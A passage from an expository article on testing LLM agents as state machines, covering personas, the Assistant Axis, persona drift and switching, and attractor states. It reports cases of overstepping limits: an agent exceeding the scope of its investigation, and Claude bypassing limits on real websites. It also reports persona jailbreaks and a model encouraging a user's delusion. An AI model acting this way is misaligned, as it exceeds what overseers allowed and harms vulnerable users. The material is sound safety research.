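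Dar used patterns in the text to sort these steps into 29 behaviors, such as tracing where data comes from, looking for existing protections and recovering from an error. On runs held back for testing, knowing the current behavior reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, which is like going from 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the behavior before the current one reduced the uncertainty by at most another 0.02 bits.

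A diagram with arrows only between consecutive behaviors therefore loses very little. But it still leaves ten likely next steps, whereas in a deterministic machine the state and input fix what happens next. Some of the remaining uncertainty presumably comes from input that the labels leave out, such as what the agent found in the file it just opened. The agent's history may still matter even though the previous label adds little information, because the agent has the full text of its earlier steps in its context. In the SWE-agent log, which uses different labels, one more step of history reduced the uncertainty from 1.06 to 0.80 bits.

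In *Taxi*, Dar compared how often each behavior occurred in different runs, using a similarity score on which identical profiles score 1. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58 on average, while one model working on two different warnings scored only 0.29. So the task influenced the path much more than the model did, which agrees with what Cho and colleagues found. The most telling result is that models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning had followed almost the same paths as models that agreed, with a difference of only 0.022. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 read the same three files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one called the code vulnerable and the other called it safe. A tester who compared their sequences of states would have found no difference before the verdict.

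Behavior also varied within the verdict step. All four models gave the correct verdict about a quarter of the time on certain flaws in web pages and network connections, and nearly 90% of the time on code that came from third parties or wasn't in real use. A tester who sampled only that code would have badly overestimated the agents' accuracy.

### Clusters appear whether or not there are groups

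In a second sorting of the same steps, Dar kept the division by tool but used a clustering algorithm within each tool. The resulting 36 categories mostly reflected the subject of the code, such as database queries or redirects, rather than what the agent was doing. Both lists are sensible and useful, but neither is the definitive list of the agents' modes.

The algorithm, k-means, works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm produces that many even if the embeddings don't form distinct groups. It places k centers among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

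Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no groups. With k = 4, the best solution cuts the line at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the points 0.24 and 0.26 land in different clusters, while 0.01 and 0.24 share one. With k = 5, the algorithm returns five equally neat clusters. Four clusters reduce the average squared distance to the center, a common measure of success, by 94% compared with a single cluster. This isn't evidence of separate groups, because the reduction would be large for almost any data. A tester would want to see a gap between the clusters, or find that they predict something the algorithm didn't use.

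Cho and colleagues ran k-means with k = 2 on the failed runs in two of their logs. On SWE-agent, it separated the 44% of failures in which the agent got stuck in long editing loops from the 56% in which it submitted a wrong answer fairly quickly. On SWE-smith, it put 122 of the 123 failures in one cluster and one in the other. The separation scores were high for both logs, at 0.89 and 0.76 out of a possible 1, even though the second "failure mode" in SWE-smith was a single unusual run.

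*Taxi* assigns each step in a new run to the nearest existing center, however far away, so a new kind of behavior gets an existing name. Text patterns are safer here because a step that matches no pattern stays unassigned, which shows that the list is incomplete.

Clusters can still help a tester decide where to look. Dar reports that one cluster from a real deployment contained steps in which an agent had gone beyond the part of a system users had told it to investigate. Each run with such a step had completed its task and looked fine on its own. Once engineers know about a pattern like this, they can write a specific check for it, which works whether or not the cluster was a real mode.

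### States imposed by design

Programmers can also build states into the harness instead of looking for them in a log. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that answer questions from a database. The harness lists the tables, then moves between states called Observe, Solve, Verify and Error until it reaches End, giving the model different instructions in each state. It moves to Error if a command returns an error, and to Verify if a query succeeds. With GPT-3.5, the success rate was 64%, compared with 51% for a standard method in which the model chooses each step itself.

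A tester can check simple rules like these thoroughly by replacing the model with a script that supplies whatever messages the test requires. Suppose the tester sorts messages into five kinds: an error, a successful look at a table, a successful query, a submission and anything else. There are six states including the start and End, so the formula for the W-method gives 6² × 5 = 180. The harness also limits the number of turns. If the limit is ten and the turn number counts as part of the state, there are about 60 states and the formula gives 18,000, which is still easy for a computer. The tester can also read the program, so there is no need to guess how many hidden states it has.

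This works only while the rules are simple. In StateFlow's formal definition, the next state depends on the current state and the entire history of the run, and the harness may use a language model to read that history and choose the next state. In the Verify state, for example, the model judges its own answer. The tester can confirm that the harness follows the model's decision, but checking whether the decision is right still requires testing the model.

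*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter design for engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded beam. The agent builds the simulation in steps. For each step, it writes commands in a state called GENERATION, checks them in VERIFICATION and fixes them in REFINEMENT if necessary. The model has to request each change of state, and the harness rejects any change that is not on its list of permitted ones. A tester can therefore confirm that the agent never moves from writing commands to the next step without passing through VERIFICATION.

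MarkovSim also makes its states easier to reproduce than those of an ordinary long conversation. Each time the agent enters one of the three working states, the harness discards the conversation and starts a fresh context of about 11,000 tokens. The layout is always the same and includes the plan for the current step and a list of what the simulation contains so far. Even in runs with more than 1,000 calls to the model, the context stayed below 55,000 tokens. A tester who has saved the files from a run can recreate the start of any state. However, the files can vary without limit, and the agent may read them at any time.

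Designed states like these meet four of the five conditions. They can be counted because the programmer listed them, the software is in exactly one at a time, it records which one, and a tester can put it in a chosen state. They fail the fifth condition, uniformity, because the model running in each state can perform well or badly.

Lei and colleagues ran six problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs gave an answer within 10% of the correct one. In one of the failures, two steps used different units. The agent noticed only at the end, and damaged the simulation while trying to repair it. In the other, the answer had the right size but the wrong sign, and neither the agent's checks nor a second AI model acting as the reviewing engineer caught the error. The state machine worked as designed in both failed runs. Across all 18 runs, eight faults passed the checks on the step where they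 occurred. Two of these were conflicts between steps that were each correct on their own, so no check on a single step could have found them.

### Permissions

A harness can also limit which tools the model may use in each state. In MarkovSim, the agent can consult the software's documentation only through a tool available in the VERIFICATION state. A tester can easily check this limit by calling the tool in every other state and confirming that the harness rejects the call.

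But the agents also have a shell in every state, which lets them run commands on the computer. Those commands can copy or delete files, so the list of permissions rules out very little. The limits that matter, such as which folders the agents can open and which networks they can reach, are then set by the computer they run on.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

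A block of this kind limits the conditions of use, like an operational design domain. A tester can check it by trying to connect to the web from inside the harness, and the result doesn't depend on which model is running or what mode it is in. But many agents need the web to do their jobs. If an agent is allowed to fill in forms on real websites, the harness can record every form it submits, but whether it submits only the forms it should depends on the model's behavior.

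## The default assistant persona and gradual drift away from it

How an agent uses its tools depends partly on the character its model is imitating. A model writing as a careful assistant will fill in a web form differently from one writing as a con artist. Nearly every product relies on the assistant persona, so a tester would want to know whether it is a separate mode and how to tell when the model has left it.

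Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain where this assistant might come from. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from sources such as books, websites and code. To predict what a politician, an angry forum user or a fictional robot would write next, it has to learn what each of them is like, which lets it imitate many characters. In post-training, developers train it on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage mostly selects and refines one of those characters, which they call the Assistant.

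The theory explains some otherwise odd behavior. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught the model to write that, but plenty of people in its pre-training text make deliveries and wear ties. Researchers also trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without including any German responses to imitate. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

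Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Post-training might also produce a mechanism that switches between characters to pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged. A tester who checked each character separately would miss this mechanism.

The theory doesn't require selection from a list of characters. In one version, the model assigns some probability to many characters, and each training example raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. The ideal reader of Mess3 text similarly spread probability over three hidden states, and its beliefs lay between the corners of the triangle. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the Assistant has a boundary, so researchers have to look for one in the activations.

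### Measuring one trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues for finding a single character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. As Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues explain in *Steering at the Source* (2026), the method uses five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait and the other tells it not to, which produces 100 flattering responses and 100 plain ones. The persona vector for flattery, v, is the difference between the two groups' average activations, like the direction for formal writing described earlier.

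Adding v to the model's activations makes it flatter more. The same direction can also be used to predict flattery. The projection of an activation onto v measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and if the value is high before the model starts its reply, the reply is more likely to be flattering.

However, the recipe returns a direction for any pair of prompts, just as k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, computed vectors for eight "reasoning personas", including a planner, a solver and a verifier, in each of four models. The eight vectors overlapped so much that they amounted to only two to four independent directions. Projections onto them predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, but projections onto random directions did so about as well.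 A sensible name for a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has a matching mode.

### 275 characters and one main axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to whole characters in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses per role. They used another language model to classify each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role, separately for full and partial performances, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

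To see how these vectors differ, they used principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first four of these directions, called components, explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma. It took eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Each vector contains thousands of numbers, so relatively few measurements capture much of the difference between characters. The same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording.

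The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the evaluators' end, at 0.03 on a scale where 0 is the nearer end and 0.5 is the middle. It was between 0.27 and 0.50 on each of the next nine components, so it is extreme on the first component but fairly average on these nine.

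Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly as a difference of means:

axis = (average for the default Assistant) − (average for all fully played roles).

In the middle layer of every model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 to the first component, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first component might measure something else in them. The axis also varies with language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the English axis in Qwen has a similarity of 0.91 to the Spanish one but only 0.38 to the Swahili one.

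The persona selection model correctly predicts that something like this axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the pre-trained version of Gemma, the role vectors were almost identical to those from the post-trained version. This is limited evidence, because both versions were processing the same responses, all written by the post-trained one. Steering gives better evidence. When the researchers pushed pre-trained models toward the Assistant end of the axis and had them continue "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose.

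Steering also changed how post-trained models behaved. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be an experienced programmer called Alex Carter. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and wrote about praying to a god of code. Llama and Gemma also shifted to mystical, theatrical prose under extreme steering.

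The axis matters for safety because many jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse, work by giving it a different persona. Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of a jailbreak persona and a harmful question. The three models gave harmful responses to 65% to 89% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the question alone. Steering toward the Assistant end reduced the harmful responses considerably. In most cases the models gave a harmless answer rather than refusing.

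### Drift during conversations

A model can also leave the Assistant's usual range without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations each about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The average position on the axis hardly changed in the coding and writing conversations, but it moved far from the Assistant end in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

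This drift can be dangerous. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were discovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered cautiously at first, but by the end it was encouraging the delusion and calling the user a pioneer.

Most of the drift may come from the user's messages rather than from the model sliding a little further on every turn. Lu and colleagues embedded 15,000 user messages for each model and used regression to predict the model's next position on the axis. The latest message alone predicted that position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous turn (R² of 0.10).

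These two results are consistent if the position depends mostly on the latest message and successive messages are similar. Suppose the message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message would then explain about 10% of the variance in the change, which matches the result. On this reading, therapy conversations move away from the Assistant because the users' messages become more emotional.

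This makes testing easier, because the model's position depends mainly on the latest input and the messages that move it are known. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations keep the model near the Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience move it away.

Earlier turns still matter, though. In another conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and it gave unethical advice for several turns. A series of ordinary how-to questions gradually brought its position back to the Assistant's range. The user then asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the reruns. The context and the position were the same each time, so a tester who knew both could not have predicted the answer.

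### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is a short conversation for a coding agent, which may take thousands of steps. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly in software engineering. At several points in each session, they copied the agent's context, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. Working on a copy leaves the original session undisturbed and lets the tester return to the same point repeatedly, much like the reset in the W-method. They also asked the question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the standard assistant, and they measured drift as the difference between the score after the real session and the score after the filler.

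The researchers tested 23 models on the context from one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen of them gave answers that scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. An agent that would normally say it has no preference might now choose Python.

The change looks more like an early switch than a gradual drift, because it was already there at the first checkpoint and did not build up. When the harness replaced a long context with a summary, the score changed by only 0.03 on average. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be real agent work in general rather than the history of one session.

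The size of the change is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points for one Claude model, but scores from other judge models differed even on the direction of the change. Among newer models tested in a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing. These results show that a model's manner can change in long coding sessions. They don't contradict the finding that coding keeps a model near the Assistant, because stating a favorite programming language is much less serious than encouraging a delusion.

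### How well position predicts harm

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has left the Assistant's range is more likely to do harm. They gave the model one of 275 roles and a harmless question, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 of these openings, each followed by the same 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so position explains about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

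Openings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Farther away, the result depended on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis can therefore show that a model has left the Assistant persona, but not which persona replaced it. A list of modes based on this axis alone would put the angel and the demon in the same mode despite their different behavior.

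### A limit instead of a list

Even so, developers can use the axis without dividing it into modes. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant. While the model runs, they replace each activation h in certain layers with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 7, then min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, and nothing changes. If the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. Capping changes only activations whose projection is below τ, whereas ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

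The researchers tried different limits and layers on Qwen and Llama. They got the best results by setting τ close to the Assistant's average value and capping eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI sentience with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion. It still accepted the role of the broker, but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

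Engineers can set a limit like this on a continuous quantity without dividing it into modes, as they do with a pump's maximum temperature. A tester can confirm by arithmetic that the projection never falls below τ in the capped layers, whatever the input. The model's behavior within the limit is harder to establish. The jailbreaks had succeeded so often that after a 60% cut, roughly a quarter to a third would still produce harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on results from these same jailbreaks and performance tests, so the reduction may be smaller on new jailbreaks.

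### A dial or separate modes

So far the Assistant looks like one end of a continuous range. A few continuous measurements describe most of the differences between characters, and steering seems to move a model between them gradually. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) adds some further support. It plots activations for questions on four topics, and each topic forms a cluster, but some clusters overlap. Because the plotting method is designed to separate labeled groups, the remaining overlap is stronger evidence than the clusters.

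But principal components cannot show whether there are gaps between characters. If 100 responses lie along a line from 0 to 10, one component explains all of the variance, whether the responses are spread evenly or split with 50 at each end. The role vectors are also averages for characters that the researchers chose to be varied, so a model that only ever fell into three of the 275 characters on its own could have exactly the same persona space.

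The smooth drift curves have a similar weakness. Each is an average over as many as 100 conversations, so it could look gradual even if every conversation changed suddenly. Suppose every conversation starts at 10 and jumps to 0 at a random turn between 1 and 15. After five turns, a third of the conversations have jumped and the average is 6.7. After ten turns, it is 3.3. The average falls in a straight line, although no single conversation was between 0 and 10 at any turn.

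A few individual conversations that Lu and colleagues plotted move gradually, including one in which a distressed user became attached to Llama. So not every departure is a jump, but these examples were hand-picked. A better test would plot individual responses from many ordinary conversations and check whether few of them fall in the middle of the axis. Even that wouldn't show whether models switch suddenly in other situations, or whether personas form a few basins.

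*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a change that looks much more like a switch. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into features, most of which are zero at any moment. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, one feature was active in 7.7% of the default Assistant's responses and in at least 90% of responses for each of four role-played characters: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. When the feature was active, its average strength was similar for the Assistant and the characters. A related feature was less clear-cut. It was active in nearly all responses for three of the characters but only 45% for the teacher, whose style was closest to the Assistant's.

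These features help produce a condition that Danilov and colleagues call "Immersive Simulation Mode". It sometimes appeared without any role-play instruction, especially when users expressed stress or anger. For example, Gemma began its reply to a playful complaint about a shared drive with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

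The researchers describe the mode as potentially graded. Their caution is justified because their autoencoder sets every feature below a built-in threshold to zero, so even a smoothly varying quantity can look as if it switches on and off. Projections tend to have the opposite effect, making personas look continuous. The characters also overlapped with the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of responses for the Assistant and all four characters.

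### Where the control sits

Izawa and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce a persona. Each layer contains a few dozen attention heads that work in parallel. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 contributed most to all six traits studied, including malice, flattery and humor. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in layer 14 contributed most. Steering these heads usually changed the trait with less damage to the text than steering the whole activation. When the researchers switched off the most important heads in layer 20 of Qwen, and then in two other layers, the persona became much weaker, but the text remained coherent and scores on a knowledge test held steady.

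Knowing which attention heads control a model's style tells a tester what to measure, but not how many styles to expect. Three heads can produce a continuous range of styles, just as one steering wheel can point a car in any direction. The location of these heads also varies between models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers of two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, so a tester would have to search for them again in each new model.

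## Sudden persona switches and conversations that settle

Personas seem to form a continuous range along the Assistant Axis, although averages over many conversations could hide sudden jumps. Two other kinds of evidence are more suggestive of separate modes. A few extra examples in a prompt can make a model change persona abruptly, and when copies of a model talk to each other for long enough, their conversations often end up much alike.

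### Adding up the evidence for a persona

If a prompt contains enough questions answered in a character's voice, a language model starts answering in that voice. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a change of belief, like the updates the ideal reader makes on Mess3 text. The model starts with a low probability for the persona, and each example raises it.

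The calculation is easier with odds than with probabilities. If p is the probability of the persona, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the examples are the prior odds times the probability of the examples if the persona is right, divided by their probability if it is wrong. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds are a starting value b plus the evidence from the examples.

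Each further example adds less evidence than the one before, so N examples give less than N times as much evidence as one. Earlier studies found that a model's error in predicting the next example shrinks as a power of the number it has already seen. Adding up contributions that shrink this way gives total evidence of γN^(1−α), where γ is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the contributions shrink.

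Steering adds a third term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log odds are a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Moving the activation m units along the persona's direction then adds the same amount, am, whatever the prompt contains. The full formula is

L = b + γN^(1−α) + am,

and the probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This last function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at a probability of one half, where L = 0. Solving for that point gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

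N* = (−(b + am)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose b = −8, γ = 2, α = 0.5 and a = 2. Before any examples, the persona's probability is about 1 in 3,000. Without steering, N* is (8/2)² = 16, so the persona becomes more likely than not at the 17th example. One unit of steering toward the persona lowers N* to (6/2)² = 9, and one unit away from it raises N* to (10/2)² = 25.

| Examples in the prompt | Log odds | Probability of the persona | Probability with one unit of steering |
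|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 25 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 36 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a particular statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that always answers "yes" matches the persona only half the time. The prompts contained up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random prompts for each of the 725 combinations of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, then fitted a, b, γ and α to these averages.

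The formula also predicted results that the researchers had left out of the fit. For Llama, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas. The formula was about as accurate for Qwen, Gemma and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to switch.

The formula predicts the left-out results well with only four numbers, but those results came from other steering strengths for the same persona. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each persona and model, so a tester can't use the fit for narcissism to predict when another persona will take over. The formula also fails under strong steering, where the answers approach a 50/50 split between yes and no even after a long prompt.

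### Ten facts about a dictator

Yes-or-no answers show only a small part of a persona. In 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found a much broader change in Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompts contained questions and answers with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, none of which identifies him on its own, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. They then asked the model either for personal details, such as its name and year of birth, or for its views on unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

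After about six facts, half of the model's personal details matched Hitler's, and after about ten it had taken on his identity. Its alignment score, a rating from 0 to 100 by another language model, fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, although none of the facts concerned politics or ethics. On a wider set of 38 questions the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, because the persona had little effect on many of them, particularly those about AI and society. A tester who knew the model had switched would still have to test its answers topic by topic.

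The share of identity answers that fit Hitler rose along the same S-shaped curve, but the point where the switch occurred depended on both the model and the character. After 32 facts about Hitler, GPT-4.1 kept an alignment score of 70 to 80, whereas Llama's fell to between 20 and 30. But a single fact about the killer robot from the *Terminator* films made 44% of GPT-4.1's identity answers fit that character, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts.

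Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 items. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a coherent character who appears often in the training text. Nearly all famous people, real or fictional, meet that condition, so a tester could easily get a model to adopt any one of these personas but could hardly list them all.

### Switching back

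Berczi and colleagues used a different setup to study whether the change can be undone. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as saying that an AI has no body and doesn't wear glasses. After two passes through the facts, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the assistant answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the answers restored only 14%.

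The formula partly explains the difference. In log odds, 71% is 0.9 and 99% is 4.6, so if fine-tuning raises the starting value b, the assistant answers have to shift the log odds much further. But the formula also predicts that enough assistant answers will always overcome any starting value, whereas Berczi and colleagues suspect that after long training the prompt hardly affects the model.

In versions trained for only one or two passes, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler persona *more* likely, which doesn't fit the formula. The researchers think the question-and-answer format raised the likelihood at first because it resembled the training data, and the content of the answers outweighed this effect only later.

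A prompt can also support two personas at once. Berczi and colleagues gave Llama a prompt that mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, and put marker words around only the Hitler facts. When the next question had the same markers, the model nearly always answered as Hitler. Without them it stayed closer to the assistant, so a tester who asked only unmarked questions would have seen little wrong.

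### Does a sudden change mean separate modes?

Bigelow and colleagues describe two phases with a boundary between them, but the probability in their formula changes gradually, so the boundary doesn't provide the sharp separation that state-by-state testing needs. In their worked case, each added example raises the log odds a little, and none raises the probability by more than about six percentage points. The probability rises from 10% at about 8 examples to 90% at about 26, which looks like a sudden switch on a chart that runs to 128 examples.

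The boundary also moves with the steering, the fine-tuning, the character and the model. This wouldn't matter if the tester could measure everything that moves it, but nobody has a list of those factors for a persona. A reactor mode's boundary also depends on several readings at once, but the rulebook lists them all.

More seriously, a formula that assumes two personas can't show that there are two. It compares the target persona with everything else combined, so it would give a probability for the target whether the rest were one assistant or fifty characters. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only two alternatives. Because they also fitted each trait separately, their results can't show whether psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism are three personas or one unpleasant character that agrees with all three sets of statements.

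The fitted probabilities are also averages over 100 prompts, so they could hide complete switches, just as averaged drift curves can. Individual replies near the crossover would be better evidence. If nearly all of them were wholly in the Hitler persona or wholly in the assistant persona, the case for separate modes would be much stronger. Early observations by Berczi and colleagues suggest that the replies are more varied than that. Some made clear that the model was imitating someone, and these could be in the first or the third person. Others gave no sign of imitation. The Hitler persona may therefore need to be split into several modes.

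Still, a smooth formula can produce fairly separate modes over a whole conversation. The model's own replies become part of its context, so if they count as evidence too, each reply in the persona makes another more likely. A few random choices early on could then move two conversations at 50% apart, one toward the persona and one toward the assistant, and each would tend to stay where it settled.

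### Models talking to themselves

The easiest way to look for this settling is to have a model talk to a copy of itself, so that everything in the context comes from the same source. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran such conversations with eight models on 20 disputed topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One copy argued for a proposal and the other against it, usually for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, subtracted the average for its topic, and then compared where the conversations ended.

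Conversations that began with the same opening statement gradually separated by model, and Ko and Geiping call the final regions "attractor-like basins". A basin is a region that a model tends to enter and stay in. To measure how separate these regions are, they divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own center. They interpret values above 1 as separation, and the scores range from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Google's Gemini Flash.

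However, this score cannot be below 1, and two identical sets of endpoints score 2. Suppose a model's endpoints are at −1 and 1 on a line, so their average squared distance from the center is 1. If another model has the same endpoints, the four squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The nearest model to each of the four was Gemini Flash, whose endpoints were on average closer to the center of the other model's region than that model's own endpoints were.

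Other measurements show a real but weak effect. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for tight, well-separated groups, was 0.066 when Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model. Random groupings almost never scored as high. The pattern also appeared when both copies were neutral discussants, so the assigned debate sides didn't cause it. When the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds, the repeats ended in similar regions.

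But a basin should also make conversations on different topics more alike. From the first turn to the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five. Ko and Geiping's results therefore support the view that each model has one broad, recognizable way of arguing. That helps identify the model, but it doesn't divide any model's behavior into modes.

Where a model settles also depends on its partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model had debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least and often drew its partner toward its own habit of commenting on the conversation. A tester who had studied two agents separately would still need to test them together.

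### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

In the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report released with the model, Anthropic describes conversations between two copies that were invited to talk freely and given no other task. In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls the same sequence, with only small differences in where the conversations ended.

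This looks more like a basin than the debates do, because conversations reached it from very different starting points. It appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which Claude had a specific role or task. In one test, where a tester was trying to draw out dangerous behavior, Claude began with detailed plans for a criminal network and ended with short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate.

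When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual material appeared. The pattern may therefore depend on an unusual situation in which two polite, enthusiastic speakers have nothing left to do and can't stop.

The end state also changed between versions of Claude, so a list of end states for one version could be useless for the next. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports 200 conversations for each of several models. With Opus 4.1, 32% of conversations ended in the bliss pattern, but none did from the 4.5 generation onward. With Opus 4.6, 57% ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end.

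*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached spiritual bliss in the first half of their conversations and stayed there, which conflicts with the claim that the pattern vanished. The conflict may come partly from the labels, because this study includes "symbolic compression" in its definition of bliss, while Anthropic lists collapse into emoji as a separate end state. Testers would have to agree on where one end state stops and another begins before counting them.

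### Agents left without a task

Agents also need something to do when they finish a job or their instructions are unclear. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents a memory and a way to message an operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Six models each had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent left a note for the next one.

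Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent invented a project, such as an algorithm based on ant colonies, and worked on it systematically. In four, it ran experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always worked on projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote philosophy, but Grok 4's runs fell into all three groups.

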